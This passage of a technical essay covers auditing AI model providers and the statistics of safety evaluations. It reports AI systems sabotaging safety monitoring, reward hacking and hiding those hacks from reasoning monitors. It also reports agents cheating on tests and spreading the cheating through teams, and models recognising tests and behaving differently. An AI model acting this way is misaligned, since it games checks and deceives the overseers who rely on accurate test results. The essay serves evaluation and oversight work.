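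The method failed to detect a small change in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1, when the honest runs of Qwen3-30B came from two types of processor. With false alarms limited to 1%, detection was no better than chance, even with 10,000 tokens. Switching processors produced an average margin of 0.02, while changing the temperature produced one close to zero, so any threshold that accepted the honest runs also accepted the wrong temperature. When the provider and auditor used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

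A simpler measure, cross-entropy, did detect a higher temperature on mixed hardware. Cross-entropy is the average of −log *p* over the provider's tokens, where *p* is the probability that the trusted copy gives each token. A higher temperature produces more unlikely tokens, which raises the average. The auditor doesn't need the seed to calculate it. However, a dishonest provider can serve a 4-bit copy, which also raises the average, and hide the change by lowering the temperature. Token-DiFR still detected this, so an auditor has good reason to use both measures.

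The threshold also depends on which hardware and software the auditor accepts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues left one serving program out of their main results for Qwen3-30B because its margins were as large as those from a mild form of quantization. That was reasonable, but an auditor who accepted the program could have missed that form of quantization. Auditors should therefore list the acceptable hardware and software before testing a provider, just as a crime laboratory should set its pass mark before a validation study.

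At temperature 0 there is no noise to reproduce, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the check without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq and SiliconFlow gave results consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but at least two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A large average margin shows that the provider ran something different, but it doesn't show that the answers were worse. A dishonest provider could run the correct model only when a customer asks for temperature 0, so an auditor needs the seed to check ordinary use.

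The same team's Activation-DiFR needs far less text. The provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations, and the auditor compares it with one from the trusted copy. This method detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. But a matching record doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because a provider could write any answer it liked, run the correct model over it, and send the resulting record.

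### Tests that need only samples

Many providers do not let customers set or see the seed. In that case, an auditor can collect answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, and test whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution. Karvonen and colleagues compare Token-DiFR with two methods of this kind.

Model Equality Testing takes a set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and a set from the provider, and measures how similar answers are within each set and between the two. Suppose the trusted copy answers a question "yes" 90% of the time and the provider's model 70% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two from the provider with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. One answer from each matches with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The test statistic is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66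 = 0.08. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same. For longer answers, the method counts how many characters or tokens match position by position. The auditor has only samples, so the statistic will rarely be exactly zero even if the distributions are the same, and the auditor has to work out how large it could be by chance.

For each prompt, the rank-based uniformity test takes one answer from the provider and typically 100 from the trusted copy. It scores each answer by how likely its tokens are under the trusted copy, then ranks the provider's answer among the others. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so provider answers that keep ranking near one end probably came from a different model.

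These tests require many more samples, and the rank-based test could not reliably detect 8-bit quantization, which Token-DiFR detected within a few thousand tokens. They are also easier to cheat, because many different sets of answers fit the same distribution. But they need very little from the provider. An auditor without the model's weights could even use Model Equality Testing to compare a service's current answers with answers collected from the same service months earlier. This would reveal a change in the model, but not whether the earlier version was the one the provider claimed to run.

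### Spot checks with proofs

A developer that keeps its weights secret could instead use cryptographic methods to prove that it ran the model correctly without revealing the weights, but these methods are extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by requiring proofs for only a few randomly chosen answers. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a short code calculated from the weights. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but it would no longer match if the provider changed them. With each answer, the provider sends a commitment to the scores the model calculated. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals its identity and demands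 a proof only after receiving the answer, when it is too late for the provider to switch models or alter the scores.

The proof compares the committed scores with those from a more precise run of the committed model. For each token, it reports the distance between the two sets of probabilities, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With Llama 3 70B, this distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens in honest runs, 1.7% when the provider used 8-bit weights, and 11% when it substituted a much smaller model. The auditor flags an answer if the distance exceeds a set limit for too many of its tokens.

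Guo and colleagues calculate how many answers the auditor has to check. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests, the proof exposes only 1% of the answers it cheated on, and honest answers never fail. Each audited request then has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of exposing the provider. For a 95% chance of catching it at least once, the auditor needs

*n* = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000

requests. This is the zero-failure bound again: 3,000 clean audits are evidence that fewer than one request in a thousand would fail. The number doesn't depend on how many requests the provider handles in total, so even a service with billions of customers' requests a day needs only 3,000 audits.

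The number of audits needed depends heavily on the assumptions. In the experiments, the proof exposed at least 40% of the answers from a substituted model, and at that rate about 75 audits would be enough. Catching a provider that used 8-bit weights on only 1% of requests would take 30,000 audits if the proof exposed 1% of those answers. Honest answers might also occasionally fail an audit. Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 would, but they extrapolated from a test of only a few thousand. To be safe, they suggest allowing three failures in 3,000 audits before accusing a provider. That rule lowers the chance of catching the cheating provider in one round from 95% to about 35%, but one that kept cheating through 30 daily rounds would almost certainly be caught.

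They also assume that the provider cheats to save money and can't recognise the auditor. Those assumptions suit a company cutting costs, but they suit an AI safety audit less well, because a developer trying to hide a dangerous model might be willing to spend more, or might cheat on only a handful of requests.

The prototype's proofs come from a secure enclave, a part of the processor designed so that even the computer's owner can't tamper with what runs there. The auditor must therefore trust the enclave's manufacturer, although the paper describes the method as working without trusted hardware. A proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer, but audits are so few that the service as a whole slows by at most 1%.

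### Fixing the seed before anyone sees the answers

An auditor can use a seed to replay an answer, but the seed doesn't show how many other answers the developer discarded. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each test prompt harmfully, depending on the seed. A developer that can try three seeds for each prompt and submit the best result will report a failure rate of 0.2³, or 0.8%. The model did produce each submitted answer, so Token-DiFR will give it a margin close to zero. A crime laboratory could cheat in the same way by rerunning a DNA program with new seeds until it got the likelihood ratio it wanted.

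*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) discusses the same problem in automated decisions by governments and companies, including the lottery for American diversity visas, where an official who can choose the random seed can control who wins. The paper recommends that the decision-maker commit to the procedure and the seed beforehand, so that others can later check that neither changed.

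For a safety test, it isn't enough for the developer to choose a seed and commit to it. If the developer already knows the prompts, it can try thousands of seeds in private and commit to the best one. Letting the auditor choose the seed has the opposite problem, since an auditor with a copy of the model could search for a seed that makes it look bad. They can avoid both problems by choosing the seed together:

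1. The developer commits to the model and to a long secret number.
2. The auditor announces the prompts and a number of its own.
3. The developer reveals its number, and the auditor checks it against the commitment.
4. Both add the two numbers and use the total to generate a separate seed for each prompt.

As long as one side picked its number at random, the other can't steer the result. A developer might still run the test, dislike the results, and claim a server crashed. The rules should therefore count a missing answer as a failure, or at least require the developer to report every attempt.

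### Who holds the weights

Token-DiFR requires a trusted copy of the weights. For an open model such as Llama or Kimi K2, anyone with enough computing power can make one. For a closed model, the developer can check its own servers, which might have exposed Anthropic's faults sooner, but an outsider has to get the weights or rely on someone who has them. That could be a government institute, or an independent company that runs the replays and publishes only the results. IMMACULATE lets the developer keep the weights secret, but requires it to build the system into its service and give the auditor proof on request. Its commitment shows that the provider kept using the same model, but someone still has to establish that this model went through the safety tests.

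The auditor should check the product around the model as well as the weights. In 2026, Anthropic published an account of three changes to Claude Code that had made its answers worse. All three were to the product around the model, and one was an instruction that limited how much the model wrote. InfoQ (2026) reports that neither Anthropic's internal tests nor its staff's own use of the product caught any of them. An auditor who replayed outputs using the new instructions would have found nothing wrong, because the model was following them. To catch such a change, the auditor has to compare the instructions, tools and filters that customers get with a record of those used in the safety tests.

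A model that passes all these checks may still be unsafe. If it gives instructions for making a weapon once in every thousand requests, replaying one of those requests with the right seed will reproduce the harmful answer almost word for word.

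## Estimating how often a model does something harmful

An auditor who has confirmed which model ran still has to find out how often it does harm. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so. In such a test, testers might ask a model to edit the program that monitors it for misbehaviour, then check whether the model weakened that program.

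### How much a test without sabotage proves

To apply the zero-failure bound to a sabotage test, the auditor needs two counts: the number of scenarios, each with its own task and opportunity for sabotage, and the number of runs of each scenario. Three tests could each have 1,700 clean runs and support very different limits at 95% confidence:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Limit if all runs are independent | Limit if scenarios may differ in any way |
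|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100 | 0.18% | 16% |
| 100 | 17 | 0.18% | 3.0% |
| 1,700 | 1 | 0.18% | 0.18% |

To derive the last column, suppose the testers picked *K* scenarios at random from a large population with an average failure rate of *μ*, and ran each one *m* times. A scenario with failure rate *p* produces no failures in *m* runs with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*, which is at most 1 − *p*. On average, a scenario therefore produces no failures with probability at most 1 − *μ*, and all *K* do so with probability at most (1 − *μ*)^*K*. This is the zero-failure calculation with *K* scenarios in place of *n* trials, so the limit does not depend on the number of runs per scenario. Extra runs do help if most scenarios have similar failure rates, but the auditor would need evidence of that.

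*Gram* (2026) tested earlier Gemini models from Google DeepMind in 17 simulated scenarios that gave the models an incentive to sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. That rate could mean that every scenario went wrong about 2.5% of the time, or that one went wrong about 42% of the time and the other 16 never did. In the second case, the standard error of the average would be about 2.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the average itself, however many times each scenario was run.

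Without both counts, the statement about Argon does not support any particular limit on the failure rate. Three scenarios with no failures would be compatible with an average failure rate of 63%, and 3,000 with one of 0.1%. An auditor should ask Google for the counts, and ask how the testers chose the scenarios and whether they discarded any runs.

A clean record would not by itself show that Argon improves on the earlier models either. If Argon sabotaged 2.5% of runs and the runs were independent, it would still have an 8% chance of completing 100 runs without sabotage. The chance would be much higher if one scenario had caused most of the earlier sabotage and the new tests left it out.

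### Why repeated runs are not independent trials

The same problem affects a failure rate above zero. Suppose a model fails 40% of the time on 10 of an auditor's 200 prompts and never fails on the other 190. Its average failure rate is 2%. The auditor runs every prompt 50 times, for a total of 10,000 runs.

If these were 10,000 independent trials, the standard error would be √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points. But the auditor has only 200 prompts, and a different 200 might have included six bad ones or fifteen. The correct formula separates the variation between prompts from the variation within them:

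SE² = *σ_B*²/*K* + *σ_W*²/(*K m*).

Here *K* is the number of prompts and *m* is the number of runs per prompt. The between-prompt variance, *σ_B*², measures how much the prompts' true failure rates differ. The within-prompt variance, *σ_W*², comes from the random draws and is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the prompts.

In the example, *σ_B*² is 0.05 × 0.4² − 0.02² = 0.0076, and *σ_W*² is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.012. The formula gives

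SE² = 0.0076/200 + 0.012/10,000 = 0.0000392,

so the standard error is about 0.63 percentage points. The 10,000 runs carry as much information about the average as 500 independent ones. A 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 3.2%, whereas the wrong formula gives 1.7% to 2.3%. An auditor who used the wrong one would accept a claim that the failure rate is below 2.5%, which these results do not support.

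The standard error is 0.99 points with one run per prompt and 0.63 with 50, and further runs of the same prompts could lower it only to 0.62. Running 10,000 different prompts once each would lower it to 0.14. An auditor who wants only the average rate should use the budget for new prompts, as long as they come from the same population and are not rewordings of the old ones. Ten versions of one scenario are likely to fail together, so they count as closer to one scenario than to ten.

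The auditor doesn't need to know either variance. It can calculate the failure rate for each prompt, take the standard deviation of those 200 rates, and divide by √200 to get the standard error. In the example, the standard deviation would be about 8.9 points, which again gives 0.63. To estimate *σ_B*² separately, the auditor takes the variance of the observed rates and subtracts the part due to random draws. That part is the average of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*m* − 1), where *p̂* is the observed rate for a prompt.

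### These prompts, or all prompts like them

Sometimes the auditor cares only about the 200 prompts, for example when checking whether a developer has fixed a known list of failures. The between-prompt term then disappears, because no other prompts could have been chosen, and the standard error falls to 0.11 points.

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all similar questions. It analyses 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks. The difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy, because the comparison of generalized accuracy must also account for uncertainty from the choice of questions.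 Safety claims about customers' use are nearly always about generalized performance.

Keller and colleagues recommend a method called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it assumes that

log(*p_i* / (1 − *p_i*)) = *β* + *u_i*,

where *p_i* is the probability of a given result on question *i*, *β* sets the overall level, and *u_i* is that question's departure from it, drawn from a bell curve. By fitting all the questions together, the method can give narrower intervals than a simple average. It also estimates how much of the variation lies between questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of questions about logical validity. On the table problems, the models answered any one question more consistently but differed more from question to question.

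The extra precision depends on the bell curve being roughly right. It would be badly wrong for the 200 prompts above, since the model never fails on 190 of them and fails often on the other ten. Evaluators can partly check the assumption, but this is easier on a benchmark where models get 83% right than on a safety test with a handful of failures. The simple average is safer for such a test, even though its interval is wider.

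This guidance is new and voluntary. In early 2026, NIST was still asking for comments on a companion draft. When it announced that draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

Government tests for sabotage have the same limits. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. In later tests, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

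A finding that one model failed twice as often as another means little without the number of failures. If two equally safe models each had the same number of independent runs and failed six times in total, the split would be 4 to 2 or more lopsided 69% of the time. With 60 failures in total, a split of 40 to 20 or more lopsided would happen only about 1% of the time. Even that split would be weak evidence about other scenarios if most of the 60 failures came from two or three scenarios.

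### What an average rate hides

Two models can have the same average failure rate and pose different risks. Compare the model that fails 40% of the time on one prompt in 20 with another that fails 2% of the time on every prompt. If a million customers each send one prompt, both models will produce about 20,000 harmful answers. But a person who wants a harmful answer can send the same prompt again:

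| Attempts per prompt | Prompts with at least one failure, if 5% of prompts fail 40% of the time | Prompts with at least one failure, if every prompt fails 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% |
| 100 | 5% | 87% |

For the uneven model, the chance that a bad prompt fails at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%, so nearly all of the bad 5% fail and none of the others do. For the even model, the chance for any prompt is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. An attacker who keeps retrying any prompt will eventually get a failure from the even model. With the uneven model, the attacker has to find a bad prompt first, but then needs two or three attempts on average. The developer may also find the uneven model easier to repair, because its failures have something in common that training or a filter could target.

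An auditor who runs each prompt once cannot tell these models apart, because each run has a 2% chance of failure with either model. The auditor can see the difference only by repeating prompts, even though repeated runs add little to the estimate of the average. Two runs per prompt give some information, since the uneven model fails both times on 0.8% of prompts and the even one on 0.04%. With 200 prompts, that is an average of 1.6 double failures against 0.08, so in practice the auditor would want more than two runs per prompt.

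The auditor should therefore report how the failure rates are spread across prompts as well as their average. It is not enough for a developer to publish only the share of prompts that failed at least once in ten attempts. A share of 18% could come from a model that fails 2% of the time on every prompt, or from one that always fails on 18% of prompts and never on the rest. The second model would give customers nine times as many harmful answers.

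### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A service may receive billions of requests a day, and no test is that large. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict the worst failures in a large population of prompts from a small sample in which the model had not yet visibly failed (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

They rely on the fact that a prompt that got a safe answer still had some probability of getting a harmful one, which they call its elicitation probability. Prompts with probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion will probably both look safe after a single run. But if several prompts in a small sample are already at one in a thousand, a larger sample will probably contain worse ones. The method has four steps:

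1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every prompt in the sample.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high. The statistics of extreme values suggests that, for many populations, these points lie close to a straight line.
4. Fit the line and extend it to rarer prompts, such as the worst one in 100,000.

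If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches, a straight line on this plot means that

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* *n*^(−*k*),

where *c* and *k* are constants that come from the fit. In other words, the exponent of *Q*(*n*), when written as a power of ten, shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in *n*. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the forecast assumes that it will go on doing so:

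| Worst prompt in | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 5% |

Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁴ by repeated sampling would take tens of thousands of runs per prompt. Jones and colleagues usually avoided this by picking one harmful sentence and multiplying the probabilities the model gave to each of its tokens, which takes a single pass through the model. This method needs the token probabilities, which an outside auditor may not have. It also leaves out every other wording of the same instructions, so it understates how often the model would provide them.

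For the main test, they chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, and had a model write 100,000 prompts that asked for instructions to make each one. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for sets of up to 90,000 or more, whose true values they could calculate. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts in the sample. The table converts their average errors into factors, so that an error of 10 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

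| Quantity forecast | Error of the new method | Error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the large set | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 prompts) | 20 | 320 |

The bell curve does badly because ordinary prompts determine its shape, which gives little information about the worst prompts. The new method is much better, but a factor of 50 is still a large error. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of its forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they may lead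 a developer to release a model it would otherwise have fixed.

The quantity in the last row of the table can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If users send *n* prompts once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p_n*).

With 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 50,000 chance of failure, it comes to 86%.

In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword that would appear in useful instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability that any one prompt would produce the keyword were off by 17 percentage points on average. The forecasts were right three times out of four about whether that probability would exceed 50%.

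They also tried the method on misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. The model answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of standing instructions, for example to act as a medical or sales assistant. When no instructions in the sample had raised the probability of the bad choice above 50%, the method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 14 points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve's forecasts. That advantage is small, and a model may act differently as an agent than when it chooses between two written options.

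The main risk in any such forecast is that the rarest failures have a different cause from the ones in the sample. If one prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that reliably makes the model misbehave, a sample of 1,000 will probably miss it, and the ten highest scores will not reflect it. The method also assumes that customers' prompts come from the same population as the test prompts, so it does not cover a change of setting or attackers who learn from failed attempts. Because the line depends on ten points, a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast. Jones and colleagues did not report uncertainty estimates for their forecasts.

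Even so, they could check their forecasts against results, at least for sets up to about a thousand times larger than the sample. Nobody could check the modelled figure of one in 146 trillion in *Anderson* that way. A forecast of frequent failures gives a developer good reason to delay a release and look for the cause. Because the method often underestimates failures, a forecast of very few is weaker evidence, and an auditor should not accept it in place of a measured limit.

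### When the grader makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that someone has correctly identified the failures. AI testers usually use another model to identify them, because there are too many outputs for people to read. In *Faithful Model Evaluation for Model-Based Metrics*, Goyal, Hu and Gupta (2023) give the example of using a toxicity classifier to compare two language models. They point out that the uncertainty is easy to calculate when the true labels are known, but that a model often supplies the labels.

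Let *p* be the true failure rate, *q* the share of failures that the grader misses, and *f* the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

*r* = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*f*,

and solving for the true rate gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *q* − *f*).

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and the grader misses 20% of failures and flags 1% of harmless outputs. The measured rate is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.79%. That is almost double the true rate, and more than half of the flagged outputs are harmless. If the model failed only 0.1% of the time, 93% of the flagged outputs would be harmless.

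The correction works only if the auditor knows the grader's error rates precisely. If the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 1.3%, a measured rate of 1.79% is compatible with a true rate of 0.6% to 1.4%. That range doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of prompts. People would have to check about 4,200 harmless outputs to estimate the false-alarm rate even that precisely.

When failures are rare, it usually takes less work to have people review everything the grader flags. This removes false alarms, apart from the reviewers' own mistakes, but doesn't find failures the grader missed. If the reviewers confirm no failures, the result therefore limits only the rate of failures the grader would have caught. After 300 independent trials with no confirmed failures, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is 0.99%. The limit on the rate of all failures is 1.2% if the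 grader misses 20% of them, and 9.9% if it misses 90%.

The miss rate is also harder to measure, because the auditor needs real failures to measure it on. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the grader misses a fifth of failures, only about one in 5,000 of the outputs it passes is a missed failure, so people would have to read many thousands of outputs to find a few. The auditor can instead plant known failures among the outputs and count how many the grader catches. But planted failures may be more obvious than the model's own, especially if the model has learned to hide its failures.

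### A shortcut that the model no longer mentions

Google saw a model become harder to grade in this way during a small training run that was not part of any production model. Reward hacking is when a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. Developers often look for it by reading the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. In this run, training penalised the reasoning itself. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

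Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions.

These percentages have different denominators. The 61% is a relative fall in how often certain words appeared, not in the number of shortcuts, and a model could use those words while deciding against a shortcut. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of all reward hacks, so they don't mean that the model hacked silently on 36.4% of its tasks. The 26% is a relative increase in signs of hacking, which may not match the number of hacks exactly.

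A count that starts from 1,000 reward hacks shows how much the interpretation matters:

| | Start of training | End, if all hacks rose 26% | End, if openly mentioned hacks fell 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | 346 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | 198 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 | 544 |

If openly mentioned hacks had fallen by 61%, the total would have fallen by almost half, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence from the solutions. If the total rose by about 26%, openly mentioned hacks fell by only 10%, while silent ones roughly quadrupled. The model may have used fewer telltale words for each hack or stopped discussing shortcuts it did not take. Either would explain why the words declined so much more than the openly mentioned hacks.

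In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall, but we cannot tell from two small runs how large the effect would be in a production model.

If an auditor finds reward hacks only by reading the model's reasoning, the miss rate, *q*, equals the silent share. Suppose the model hacked on 5% of tasks both before and after training, and the auditor had no false alarms. The measured rate would fall from 4.4% to 3.2%, an apparent 28% improvement. Even if the true rate had risen by 26%, the measured rate would have fallen by 10%. The auditor therefore has to remeasure the miss rate after each round of training by checking the solutions for shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention.

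## When a failure rate changes with the setting

A model's failure rate can also depend on whether it works alone or with other models. Many customers now run models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools and little supervision, and let several agents build on one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how much the presence of other agents changes one kind of failure, cheating on programming tests. The study included 17 experiments, six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and predictions before running it. At least 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

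### Cheating alone and in a team

Each agent got a programming problem and a file of tests for its code to pass. One test accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code that treated particular test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass that test, for example by writing code that checked for the test's input and returned the wrong answer.

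When gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 or 16 agents with a shared record of the code each teammate submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, even if it passed by cheating. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work.

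That comparison could exaggerate the effect, because accepted cheats turn up more often on problems where cheating is easy. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record and varied only their number:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

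In teams, gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated 44% of the time, far above the 7% for agents working alone, even though the team agents had seen no accepted cheat. The likely reason is a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

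Rejecting cheats had a limited effect on whether later agents cheated. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, the exception among the models, reported the faulty test in all 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view. If the runs were independent, the zero-failure bound on its failure rate would be 3.5%. Most of the experiments used 14 problems six times each. If this one did too, the bound is 19% with no assumption about how the problems differ.

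Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This is weaker causal evidence than the planted records, because Vaid controlled only which agents were next to the planted cheater. If two neighbours both cheat, each can also count as having a cheating neighbour, regardless of which one cheated first.

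An auditor who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have correctly measured a 7% cheating rate but learned little about how often it cheats in a team. Vaid's tasks invite cheating, since honest code could not pass, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. But cheating can also start and spread without one. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) describes how Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the exploit spread within 27 minutes. Overall, 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

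First cheats are not rare either, at least in some kinds of test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, where cheating meant going outside the set limits. Across 475 runs per model, cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

### When failures come in clusters

Suppose a model cheats once in 1,000 runs when it works alone, and 94% of agents cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. If *m* agents share a record, the chance that at least one cheats in the first round is 1 − 0.999^*m*. If every agent reads the record, the second round looks like this:

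| Agents sharing a record | Chance of a cheat in the first round | Average cheating rate in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 256 | 23% | 21% |

When a rare failure spreads this easily, the second-round rate is roughly the solo rate multiplied by the team size, unless the team is large.

Testing whole teams gives the auditor the right setting but far fewer independent trials. Suppose the auditor runs 20 teams of 16 and none of the 320 agents cheats. If the agents were 320 independent trials, the zero-failure bound would be 0.93% of agents. But if one cheat leads nearly the whole team to cheat, there are only 20 independent trials, one per team. The bound is then 14% of teams, or about 13% of agents.

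A clean record is weaker evidence of a low failure rate when failures cluster. If 5% of agents cheated independently, the chance of a clean record from 320 of them would be one in 13 million. If the same 5% came in clusters, so that either 94% of a team cheated or nobody did, 20 teams would produce a clean record 34% of the time.

In Vaid's networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem (the study counts an agent again in each round). Treating them as independent trials would put an upper limit of 0.1% on the cheating rate. Yet cheating reached 30% on the first problem, with the same model in the same kind of network. To show that cheating breaks out in fewer than 1% of such networks, an auditor would need 299 networks without cheating, each with its own problem, or more than 76,000 agents in total.

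Clustered failures also weaken safeguards that rely on several copies of a model. When two reviewers each miss 10% of cheats, only 1% get past both if their mistakes are independent, but 10% do if the reviewers are copies of one model and overlook the same cheats. Drawing on recent attacks involving groups of agents, Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the safety of individual agents often does not carry over to the group and that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies.

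### Can models tell a test from real use?

A test can also mislead because the model recognises it and behaves differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether a user or an evaluator would receive the output. For each model, they chose the questions that produced the most accurate answers. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

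These figures measure what models can recognise when asked, so Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The real-use transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Scores also depended on which model had written the transcript, so the models being scored were responding partly to style.

Counting how often a model mentions a test would be simpler, but it can miss many cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six open models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations. Yet on an honesty test, at least 94% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised the test. The difference in internal activity may partly reflect the topics of the prompts, so it does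 not prove that the models knew they were being tested.

### How much recognition matters

The effect on a measured failure rate depends on how often the model recognises the test and how much it then changes. Let *a* be the share of test runs that it recognises, *r* its failure rate in those runs, and *u* its failure rate in the others. The auditor measures

*a r* + (1 − *a*) *u*.

Suppose the model correctly classifies 80% of test runs as tests and misclassifies 10% of real use as tests. If it fails in 5% of the runs it classifies as real use and in none of those it classifies as tests, the auditor measures a failure rate of 1%, while customers experience 4.5%. If classifying a run as a test only halves the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, the auditor measures 1.2% and customers experience 1.9%, an error the auditor could accept, unlike the first.

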